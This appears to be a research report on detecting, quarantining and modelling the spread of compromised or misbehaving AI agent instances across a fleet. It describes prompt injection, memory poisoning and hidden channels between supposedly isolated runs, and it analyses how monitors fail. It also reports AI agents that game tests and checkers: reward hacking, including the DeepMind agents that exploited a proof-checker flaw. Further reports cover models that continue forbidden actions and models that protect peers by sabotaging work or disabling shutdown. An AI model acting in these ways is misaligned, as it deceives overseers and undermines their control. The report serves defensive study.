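3. Another model checks each record on the path. It decides whether the agent's state was harmful and whether the trouble came from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself.
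4. A harmful record with no harmful record before it counts as a source.
5. PropGuard repairs only the sources, for example by cleaning a memory or running a tool again. It then replays everything that depended on them.

Replaying works well when the agents have only exchanged text, but it can't take back an email an agent has already sent or a payment it has made.

### Reading internal activity

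All of these detectors depend heavily on what agents write. The detector of Xu, Tan and colleagues, AcMAS, instead uses the numbers inside the model as it generates a reply. It needs a reference for normal activity, which the operator can make from about 50 harmless runs:

1. For each reply in the harmless runs, record the activity in the model's last layer at the end of the reply. This is a long vector. Scale every vector to the same length and average them.
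2. During normal use, record the same kind of vector for each new reply and measure how far its direction is from the reference. The distance is 0 if the directions are the same and grows as they diverge.
3. Flag the agent if the distance is more than 0.12.
4. Shift the flagged agent's activity towards the reference and generate the reply again.

The size of the shift depends on the distance. At a distance of 0.35 or more, AcMAS moves the activity all the way to the reference. At 0.20, it moves the activity (0.20 − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), or about 35 percent, of the way.

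Xu and colleagues report their results as *F1* scores. F1 combines *recall*, which is another name for the detection rate, with *precision*, the share of flagged agents that really are bad:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 20 percent of the agents in a group are compromised and a detector flags every agent, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.2, so its F1 is only 0.33 out of a possible 1.

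The tests covered prompt injection, tool attacks and memory poisoning in groups of 8 to 80 agents, with up to 40 percent of them compromised. When all the agents acted in synchronized rounds, AcMAS had an average F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.72 for G-Safeguard. When each agent acted whenever its own task was ready, as in many real systems, AcMAS scored 0.93 and G-Safeguard averaged about 0.43. The paper's abstract gives 0.38 for the rival graph-based detectors as a group. G-Safeguard's score probably dropped because it learned from conversations with regular rounds, while AcMAS examines each reply by itself.

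Detection with AcMAS adds only about 0.2 percent to the time the model takes to answer. But, like the probes that estimate an agent's confidence, AcMAS needs access to the model's internal activity, which customers who use a model over the internet normally lack. It also does worse at first when the agents start a new kind of work, and recovers after the operator adds 50 to 100 harmless examples of that work.

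In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva propose monitoring agents while they choose an action, so that the system can prevent a likely mistake. In one game they describe, each agent knows part of the solution, and any agent can end the game by giving a final answer, even if it is unsure. One premature answer makes the whole group fail, even without an attack.

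Uncertainty is a useful warning sign for such mistakes because it appears before the damage. It may be a poor sign of a hijacked instance, though, because an agent that has accepted an injected instruction may be quite certain about what to do next.

### Which detector works best?

*PropGuard* reports the widest comparison of these detectors on the same test. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o-mini agents that misbehaved after three rounds in randomly connected groups. The prompt injection column is for common-sense questions.

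| Detector | Prompt injection | Tool attack | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 48.3 | 45.7 |
| G-Safeguard | 27.3 | 25.3 | 18.3 |
| GUARDIAN | 31.0 | 22.3 | 17.7 |
| INFA-Guard | 28.7 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| PropGuard | 18.3 | 7.3 | 7.7 |

PropGuard has the best result in every column, but it's unclear how much weight this deserves. INFA-Guard's own paper used the same model, the same kind of network and the same set of tool attacks, also for three rounds. INFA-Guard left only 2.1 percent of the agents misbehaving there, compared with 17.7 percent in this comparison, and the lower figure would have beaten PropGuard. Small differences in set-up evidently matter a great deal, and each team probably knows best how to tune its own detector. All four detectors seem much better than no defence in these tests, but their order is less certain.

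The attacks in these tests were also mostly fixed in advance. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* warns that detectors that rely on message similarity become less effective against attackers who adapt to them.

### Removing the agent or repairing it

Once a detector flags an agent, the system can remove it, cut off its messages, replace it or repair it. Comparing whole defences doesn't show which response is best, because the detectors differ too. A few experiments kept the detector the same and changed only the response.

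In one test of AcMAS, five agents each had a different job in answering a multi-step question, such as identifying the people or things in it or retrieving documents. When AcMAS corrected the flagged agents, 98 percent of the runs produced a final answer. When it isolated them instead, only 68 percent did, because the remaining agents were missing a step they needed.

Xu and colleagues give an example in which a group of agents must name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. An agent with a poisoned memory reports that Tolkien was born in England. If the system removes that agent, nobody supplies a birthplace and the group can't answer. If the system corrects the agent instead, it reports Bloemfontein, and the next agent works out that this is in South Africa.

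*PropGuard* compares repairing the source with cutting it off. *INFA-GUARD* reports results for AgentXposed, a detector that questions suspicious agents and looks for signs of hidden intentions. One version removes the suspect, and the other tries to persuade it to return to its task. In the table, success for AcMAS means that the run produced an answer. For the others, it means that most of the group answered correctly or resisted the attack.

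| Detector and test | Success with removal or cutting off (%) | Success with repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS, memory poisoning | 68 | 98 |
| PropGuard, prompt injection | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| PropGuard, tool attack | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| PropGuard, memory poisoning | 85.0 | 93.3 |
| AgentXposed, common-sense questions | 51.7 | 46.7 |
| AgentXposed, arithmetic | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| AgentXposed, tool attack | 51.7 | 53.3 |
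| AgentXposed, memory poisoning | 75.0 | 75.0 |

Repair did better with AcMAS and PropGuard but had mixed results with AgentXposed. AgentXposed was a fairly weak defence overall, and on arithmetic both versions did worse than the 81.7 percent achieved with no defence. A better response to a detector's flags can't help much if the detector often flags the wrong agent.

Removal does less harm when the agents are interchangeable. The four agents in GUARDIAN's tests all had the same job, so the group could lose one and still answer. Removing agents also saved money, because fewer were left to run.

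A fleet is usually in between. Its instances can all do the same work, but each may be the only one working on a particular customer's task. Removing an instance stops that task, although starting a new one is easy. INFA-Guard's method of copying a healthy agent, including its memory, would be a poor choice here because the copy would contain another customer's notes. Starting a new instance with a clean context and the original task makes more sense.

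AcMAS corrects the reply but does not delete the false memory that caused it, so the same entry could affect the agent's next task or another instance that reads the same store. These tests hardly measure this weakness. Cleaning the memory, as PropGuard does, removes the cause if the system has found the right entry. None of these repairs takes away a compromised instance's credentials while somebody checks whether the repair has worked.

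### When bad instances are rare

An operator would hope for bad instances to be much rarer than in these experiments, but when they are that rare, most flags are wrong. In the earlier example of 10 bad instances in a fleet of 10,000, a detector with a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate flags an average of 9.5 bad instances and about 100 good ones, so only about 9 percent of its flags are correct.

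A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is better than the 4 to 7 percent that AcMAS achieved, and G-Safeguard's rate in the same tests was at least 20 percent. In one memory-poisoning test, AcMAS had a detection rate of 94 percent, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a precision of 95 percent, which is possible only if about half of the cases it judged were bad. In the fleet of 10,000, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 9 correct flags and 500 false ones. Precision would fall to about 2 percent, and F1 would fall from 0.94 to 0.04.

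An F1 score from a test with many bad agents is therefore a poor predictor of a detector's performance in a fleet with few. The detection and false-alarm rates are more useful to an operator, who can combine them with the expected share of bad instances. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1 percent for half the flags in this fleet to be correct.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the operator applies another test, also with a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, to the 109 or so instances that the first one flagged. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, about 10 instances remain flagged, 9 of them bad. The second test misses about half a bad instance on average. Because it covers only about 1 percent of the fleet, it can be slow and expensive, and a person could do it.

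The two tests may make the same mistakes, however. Suppose half of the first test's false alarms come from something that also triggers the second. For instance, a customer may have hired an instance to look for security holes in the customer's own software, and both tests may mistake this for an attack. The second check then clears almost none of those 50 instances:

| Checks | Bad instances flagged | Good instances flagged | Correct flags |
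|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Two, independent | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Two, sharing half of the false alarms | 9 | 50 | 15% |

The second check should therefore use different evidence. If the first compares internal activity, the second could look up whether the customer authorised the work.

The response can also depend on how many checks have flagged an instance. Generating a corrected reply in AcMAS adds about 12 percent to the model's usual running time. Correcting 500 healthy instances by mistake would therefore slow each one only slightly, while quarantining them could interrupt the work of 500 customers. An operator could correct or slow down an instance after one flag, and quarantine it only after a second check also flags it. Waiting for the second check would take too long if the instance is about to do something irreversible, such as publishing software.

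### From small groups to a fleet

The experiments used small groups, often four to eight agents and at most 80, all working on the same question. Most instances in a fleet work separately. G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN, INFA-Guard and the contribution method all need messages between agents, so they have little to examine when an instance works alone. For example, the Claude instance that handled bug reports for Cline was compromised by the title of a report, and no other instance was involved. A detector that reads the model's internal activity could in principle have examined that instance, but only Anthropic could have run it, since Cline had no access to that activity.

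The researchers also planted almost all of the faults, with GUARDIAN's tests of spontaneous false claims the main exception. Planting faults lets them calculate exact detection rates, but it makes the tests easier in some ways, because a detector often trains on the same kinds of attack it later has to find. None of the tests covers an agent that loses an instruction during a long task, as Summer Yue's email agent did, or one whose output gets worse because of faulty hardware.

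Bad agents were also common. The smallest groups typically had one in every four or five, and AcMAS was tested with up to 40 percent. A high share of bad agents raises precision, as the arithmetic above shows, but it also gives an attack more agents to spread from. A single bad instance among thousands may be harder to find but easier to contain.

Clones also differ from these groups in that some of the tests gave each agent its own role. A document retriever and a fact checker write different things even when both are healthy, and a detector has to allow for that. A hundred instances answering the same kind of billing question should resemble each other much more closely, so AcMAS might well raise fewer false alarms among them, although nobody has tested this. An operator whose fleet does many kinds of work would probably need a separate reference for each kind.

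The similarity of clones does not help detect a fault in the weights. The operator would record the "harmless" runs on the same faulty model, so the reference would include the fault. Every instance could then stay within the normal distance, and AcMAS would flag none of them.

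## Model and experiments: how bad behaviour spreads and how fast quarantine must be

A detector needs time to flag a bad instance, which may turn others bad in the meantime. Detectors such as INFA-Guard and PropGuard trace this spread inside a small group, but their tests don't show how quickly an operator must act to protect a whole fleet. Epidemiologists answer the same question about diseases with models of how often a case infects others and how long it stays infectious.

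Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied such a model to AI agents in *Agent Smith*. They simulated up to a million copies of one AI model under an attack like the one in the *Cowpox* experiments, with a doctored image spreading as agents chatted in pairs. They planted the image in one agent, and after 27 to 31 rounds nearly every agent was producing harmful text. In their analysis, the spread dies out if the chance of passing the image on in a chat is at most twice the chance that an agent loses it in a given round. The factor of two arises because only the agent asking the questions can pass the image on, and an agent has that role half the time.

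### An epidemic model of AI instances

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, adapt the standard disease model to agents that go wrong without an attacker. They track single sessions of an agent, in other words instances, and put each one in one of four states:

- *Susceptible*: the instance has a clean context.
- *Exposed*: it has received part of a bad instance's work but has not acted on it.
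- *Infected*: it has adopted the bad plan, and can act on it and pass it on.
- *Recovered*: it has corrected itself, or the operator has quarantined or reset it.

The weights stay the same throughout, and only the context changes. An instance that the operator has reset is not immune and can catch the same plan again.

An outbreak needs a first case. If an instance goes wrong on its own with probability *p* at each decision, and the fleet makes *M* decisions, the chance of at least one first case is

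1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*.

Suppose an instance has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong at each decision. Ordinary testing would probably never reveal this. But if 10,000 instances each make 100 decisions a day, they make a million decisions in total, and the chance that at least one instance goes wrong on a given day is 63 percent.

What happens next depends on the *reproduction number*, the average number of further instances that one bad instance turns bad before it recovers or the operator stops it:

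*R* = *λq* / *γ*.

Here *λ* is the number of other instances that receive the bad instance's work per hour, and *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts it. *γ* is the hourly rate at which bad instances recover or the operator stops them, so a bad instance stays active for 1/*γ* hours on average.

If *R* is below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last on average, and the outbreak dies out. Its expected size, including the first case, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + ... = 1 / (1 − *R*). If *R* is above 1, each generation tends to be larger than the last, and the outbreak may continue until few susceptible instances remain.

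For a mixed population, Wu and colleagues replace the single number with a table with an entry for each pair of models, because one model may resist a plan that another readily adopts. The single number is enough for a fleet of clones, since they all run the same model.

### How long the operator has

Suppose a bad instance passes its work to two others an hour, and 40 percent of recipients adopt the bad behaviour. The instance then turns 0.8 others bad per hour, so *R* is 0.8 times the number of hours it stays active. To keep *R* below 1, the operator has to stop bad instances in less than 1.25 hours on average.

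| Average time until stopped | *R* | Expected outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.4 | 1.7 instances |
| 1 hour | 0.8 | 5 instances |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.93 | 15 instances |
| 2 hours | 1.6 | can run away |

The outbreak grows steeply near the threshold. Taking ten minutes longer than an hour triples its expected size.

These are averages, and single outbreaks vary a lot. Suppose a bad instance is equally likely to be stopped in any minute, however long it has been active. When *R* is 0.8, more than half of first cases infect no other instance, while a few outbreaks grow to much more than five instances. When *R* is 1.6, about 63 percent of outbreaks still die out by chance. In the rest, the number of bad instances doubles roughly every 2.3 hours at first. An operator with slow quarantine could therefore see several outbreaks die out and wrongly conclude that the response was fast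 enough.

The average also has to include the bad instances that the detector misses. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of them, after half an hour on average, and the other 10 percent run until their tasks end eight hours later. The average time is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.25 hours,

which is exactly the threshold. The tenth that the detector missed would cause almost two thirds of the spread. In this example, making the detector faster would help less than a time limit on every instance.

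The operator can also reduce contacts. In a similar model in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a paper on AI trading agents, only the product of contacts and adoption matters, so halving either has the same effect. In the example, halving contacts to one an hour would double the time available, to 2.5 hours. Holding back a suspect instance's outgoing messages, as G-Safeguard does, may therefore be a good first response.

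A board that every instance reads is the opposite case. One post on a board with 1,000 readers reaches 999 other instances, so *R* stays below 1 only if fewer than about one reader in 1,000 adopts the plan. If all 999 read the post before the operator removes it, stopping its author achieves very little. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* adds that agents all running on one model lack the variation in adoption that would otherwise slow the spread.

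### What the model assumes and leaves unmeasured

The formula for first cases assumes that decisions go wrong independently. Wu and colleagues note that a shared prompt or model version can make failures cluster, so the formula does not cover common-mode failures.

The formula for *R* assumes that each contact is independent and reaches an instance that is still susceptible. This is reasonable early in an outbreak but not later, when many contacts go to instances that are already bad.

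It also gives every instance the same contacts and the same chance of adoption. Real spread may be much more uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured it in 12 simulations of 30 personal assistants whose users exchanged files. The assistants had private memories and couldn't message each other, but text planted in a few files could enter an assistant's memory and then the files it wrote. Each early case infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, but 53 percent of infected assistants infected nobody, and the top 20 percent caused 69 percent of all transmissions. An operator in this position would benefit from checking the instances with the most readers first.

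The same simulations show a more serious gap in the formula, which assumes that a bad instance stops spreading bad behaviour when the operator stops it. Its files remain and can infect instances that read them. In one run, a single file infected new readers over 41 time steps, and the chain it started included 22 of the run's 30 infections. Resetting an assistant's memory did not end an outbreak, because the next bad file could infect that assistant again.

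A shared file can keep spreading bad behaviour after the instance that wrote it has been quarantined. In the earlier example, an operator who stops a bad instance after one hour gets an *R* of 0.8. Suppose the instance also leaves behind a file that a new instance opens every four hours, and the operator finds the file after a day. Six instances will have read it by then, and at 40 percent adoption, 2.4 of them turn bad, which raises *R* to 3.2.

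The largest uncertainty is in the model's numbers. Wu and colleagues did not measure contact rates or recovery times, which they say require experiments on whole groups of agents. Their experiments give only rough proxies for first cases and adoption. The two contacts an hour and 40 percent adoption used above are illustrative.

### Carrying on with someone else's bad plan

Wu and colleagues tested adoption with *RogueHandoff-20*, a set of 20 simulated office and technical tasks, such as approving a refund or releasing software. In each task, two tools let the agent look up the facts, including a rule against some action. A third tool carries out the forbidden action, and a fourth resolves the matter safely.

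Each model received every task in three versions. In the normal version, a user made a legitimate request. In the direct version, a user asked for the forbidden action. In the handoff version, the model was given the record of an agent that had received the same forbidden request, looked up the facts and called the harmful tool, but had not yet received a result. The only new message was "Continue". A model with weakened safeguards had written these records in advance.

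The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the model carried out the forbidden action.

| Model | Normal | Direct request | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 |

The models rarely did harm on normal tasks, but did so in 40 to 95 percent of tasks after inheriting a bad plan. Three of them were also much more likely to continue someone else's harmful action than to obey a direct request for it. Tests of how well a model refuses harmful requests would therefore overestimate how well it resists a misbehaving agent.

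Whether the record ends with a complete tool call seems to matter more than its length. Wu and colleagues repeated the handoff with only the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of the earlier agent's output. DeepSeek's rate of harm fell to zero, from 85 percent with the full record. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of 60 trials, and in all six the shortened record ended with a complete tool call.

An operator who starts a replacement instance from the saved conversation and tells it to continue recreates the conditions of the handoff test. It would be safer to remove any unfinished actions from the record first and have the replacement check what it is allowed to do.

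The results can't be used directly as *q* in the formula. Each model attempted each task once per version, so the percentages are imprecise. A model that did no harm in 20 trials could still have a true rate of harm as high as 14 percent. The test also counted harmful actions and did not check whether the agent passed the plan on. The bad plan appeared as the agent's own earlier work, which may be more persuasive than a message from a peer. If adoption were 95 percent, the operator in the earlier example would have 32 minutes instead of 75.

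A low rate of harm doesn't prove recovery either. In the 60 DeepSeek trials with a shortened record, the model never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 of them and left the matter unresolved in the other 38.

### Channels between supposedly separate runs

The contact rate includes channels the operator doesn't know about. Wu and colleagues looked for such channels in 14 public set-ups for testing AI agents, where each run is supposed to be separate. They mostly read the source code and settings, but also ran five small experiments.

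One experiment used mini-SWE-agent, a program that runs coding agents in *containers*, which are partly sealed software environments on a shared computer. With the default settings, two containers joined the same network. Wu and colleagues started a small service in one container and put three random markers in it, and the other container could read all three. When they switched off the second container's network access, it could no longer read the markers but could still do its local work.

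Another program, Harbor, gave each run its own network, and the same kind of attempt failed. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, two attempts at a task shared a workspace, so one could overwrite the other's files. Some set-ups for testing web agents use the same website accounts for different runs, which might also let information pass between runs.

The experiments involved no AI model, and the researchers supplied the address of the other container, so the results show that a path existed but not that an agent would find and use it. Agents can find such paths in some systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a software package store in July 2026.

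A hidden channel makes both parts of the calculation wrong, because the contact rate is higher than the operator believes and quarantine may cut off an instance's messages but leave the channel open. Any operator can repeat the marker test by writing a random string in one instance's environment and trying to read it from others. Wu and colleagues recommend also looking for the string in later runs, because a shared file can connect instances that never ran at the same time.

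### How cheating spreads through a team

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 coding agents to test whether it spreads between them. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Most of the experiments used copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so they resemble a fleet more closely than many other group experiments do.

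Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The agent could submit the correct program anyway or report the faulty test, but its instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test. Agents working alone broke this rule 7 percent of the time.

Agents in teams could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat from a teammate, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

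Cheating also began without any example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence. A careless line in a shared prompt could therefore make many instances behave badly at once, and an operator might mistake this for contagion.

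A further experiment separates the two by keeping the instructions the same and changing only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example had most of the effect. This suggests that an operator gains little by removing two of three copies of a bad example.

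Detecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a detection rate above 99 percent. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all labelled "rejected", and 34 percent of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so the rejected cheats still showed agents a way to pass it. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheats would have worked better.

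Replacing the agent considerably reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty. The rate was 32 percent for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. No agent or code was labelled as honest or cheating. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted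 cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

Not all of this cheating was contagion, so an operator who traced every case back to the planted cheater would be wrong about many of them. The 11 percent amounts to about 21 agents in each network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheaters can't have copied it. Vaid suggests that large teams or failing teammates might explain these cases. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty.

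The spread also depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated in any round.

### Differences between models

In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But other versions of Claude have cheated in similar experiments. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated, then gave the code those models wrote to other models as examples. When given five examples from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74 percent of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 16 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.2 percent.

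Even the low figure was not very reassuring, because when GPT-5.5 failed on its first attempt and received the error messages, it went on to cheat in 14.5 percent of cases with three examples and 24.9 percent with ten. Testing only first attempts would have missed this later cheating.

A fleet runs on one model, so a new version could move every instance from one end of this range to the other. An operator would need to re-estimate *q* after each model change.

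Hu and colleagues also followed cheats along chains of agents, in which each agent's passing code became the examples for the next. The original cheater took part only in the first step. They derived a reproduction number for this situation:

*R* = *kθ* / *u*.

Here *k* is the number of examples each agent sees, *θ* is the chance that it cheats when exactly one example is a cheat, and *u* is the chance that it passes when no example is a cheat. Honest successes slow the spread because they compete with cheats for places among the next agent's examples.

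Suppose each agent sees five examples and adopts a single cheat 10 percent of the time. On easy problems, which it passes honestly 80 percent of the time, *R* is 5 × 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.6, and the cheat dies out. On hard problems, which it passes honestly 30 percent of the time, *R* is about 1.7 and the cheat spreads, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

Hu and colleagues found this pattern with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On hard problems, its estimated *R* was above 1 when the examples included comments justifying the cheat, and cheating increased along the chain. The comments also became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next. It would have been too late to quarantine the first cheater because it had already left.

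In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used repeated rounds of selection to find messages that would make agents adopt an idea and pass it on. The ideas included a love of whales and the belief that AI should dominate humans. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt the belief in AI dominance at all. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

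Cheating may spread more easily because it helps the agent with its own task. An agent gains little from adopting a stranger's ideology, but it may need a way past a test that honest work can't pass. The warning in *Mind Viruses* also covered only ideas that spread themselves. In Vaid's experiments, every agent had instructions forbidding the cheat, and most cheated anyway once they saw an accepted example.

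### One hundred research agents

Google DeepMind observed a similar outbreak without planting the first case. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the experiment, in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could use a public board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. DeepMind instructed the agents not to bypass the checks and warned them that any attempt would earn no credit.

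In just under an hour, the agents honestly solved 37 problems. Then one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the software that checked submissions. An agent could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that the statement became trivially true, while its text looked unchanged. Prover-theta saved the trick in its memory. Other agents searching the library for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out the trick and copied it into their own notes. Within 27 minutes, agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

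The agents fell into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Audited, warned, boycotted or complained | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The rules of the task encouraged the cheating. Each problem went permanently to whoever submitted first, so honest agents had fewer and fewer problems left to work on. One agent that changed its mind reasoned that the threat of punishment was probably a bluff, because its peers had cheated without consequences.

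Stopping a bad instance within 75 minutes, as in the earlier example, would have been much too slow here. Even stopping prover-theta after ten minutes might not have helped, because its proofs would still have been in the library. Pausing additions to the library would have blocked the main route of spread, and nobody would have needed to know which agents were cheating.

The agents that objected could not do this, and the cheating continued while they protested. Some sent complaints through a feedback channel that they believed went to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the researchers did so after the run. One agent, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test, refused to use it, posted a warning and filed a bug report.

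### What peer reports are worth

In the DeepMind case, peer reporting looks quite promising as a way to detect problems. Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 24 (63 percent) opposed it in some way. Of the 86 that never cheated, 28 percent opposed it. If each honest instance independently had a 28 percent chance of raising an alarm, at least one of ten would do so 96 percent of the time. Copies of one model may not act independently, though the DeepMind agents responded in very different ways despite having the same weights.

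Nobody knows how often instances would falsely accuse their peers. The Next Web gives no figure, and a run full of real cheating is a poor place to measure false alarms. If each instance in a fleet of 10,000 did ten tasks a day and wrongly reported a peer once in 1,000 tasks, the operator would receive 100 false reports every day.

Reports with evidence are much easier to handle. Anyone could have rerun prover-rho's test and confirmed the flaw within minutes, without trusting prover-rho. As in *PeerReview*, evidence also keeps a compromised instance from getting healthy ones quarantined through false accusations. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper arguing that AI agents should be allowed to report wrongdoing, likewise calls for verification and for protection against false reports and manipulation.

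Peer reporting, like the detectors that read messages between agents, can't catch an instance that works alone. The instances that do notice bad behaviour may also be the least likely to object. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, knew of no OpenAI agent that had tried to report or stop the others in the July incident. Anderson suggests this may be because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat.

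Some models may even protect a bad peer. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all the models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model, for example by deliberately introducing errors or disabling a shutdown process. An instance might therefore stay silent if it expects its report to get a peer shut down. Reporting a flawed test or a false proof may avoid this problem, because the instance doesn't have to name a culprit.

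Reports can warn other instances as well as the operator. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted one warning in the team chat, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did. If a bad instance has two contacts an hour and stays active for an hour, the first warning would lower *R* from about 1.5 to 0.3, the same reduction as stopping the instance five times as fast.

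The warning had to appear early and in the right place. Despite a warning, 82 percent of agents cheated when the record had already labelled the cheat "accepted", compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label. A note placed in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference. Adding a line to say that an audit had overturned the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

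Most of the benefit would therefore be lost if people didn't read the reports until the next morning. Software could hide the disputed item from other instances after the first report, until somebody has checked it. If the report were false, the fleet would lose access to one library entry for a few minutes, and the accused instance could keep working.

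## Measurements of deployed services: finding degraded and drifted copies

A fault in the hardware or software that runs an instance can also make it worse, even with no attacker and no bad example from a peer. In a live service, nobody plants these faults or labels the affected instances, so the operator has to infer them from complaints, test scores and changes in the output.

### Three bugs in one summer

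Three infrastructure bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025 show how difficult it can be to find degraded copies. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains what each bug did.

The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers being prepared for contexts of up to a million *tokens*, the word fragments a model reads and writes. This affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16 percent on August 31.

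Some users were affected repeatedly because the routing was "sticky". Once the wrong kind of server had answered a message, follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Suppose 1,000 users each send 20 messages, and 0.8 percent of all messages are misrouted. If each message went to a random server, about 148 users would have at least one misrouted message, and most of those would have only one. With completely sticky routing, 8 users would have all 20 messages misrouted and the other 992 would have none. In reality, about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

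The second bug began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third bug was harder to find because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and even switching on a debugging tool could change the result. Before the serving software draws the next token, it narrows the choice to the most probable ones, and on TPUs Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, in which parts of the software calculated with different precision and could pick different tokens as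 the most probable. In late August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in the approximate method, which sometimes dropped the most probable token. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (Anthropic, reprinted in Willison, 2025). A coding agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message and fix it, so it can still pass a test that scores only the final program.

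The small share of bad requests was probably another reason. If 0.8 percent of requests go wrong, the fleet-wide average score falls by less than one percentage point, even if every affected answer fails. A test prompt sent through the normal routing also had only a 0.8 percent chance of reaching a wrong server, so an operator would have needed 287 such prompts for a 90 percent chance of reaching one.

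Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The reports they received were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. On September 9, Anthropic announced in its incident log that it had found and resolved two issues. It was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1, and the final total was three issues.

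Separating the data by platform might have helped. At its worst, the routing bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests overall but only 0.18 percent of those through Amazon's cloud service, and the two TPU bugs did not affect customers of other companies' platforms. Since the weights were the same everywhere, a difference that large suggests a fault in the servers.

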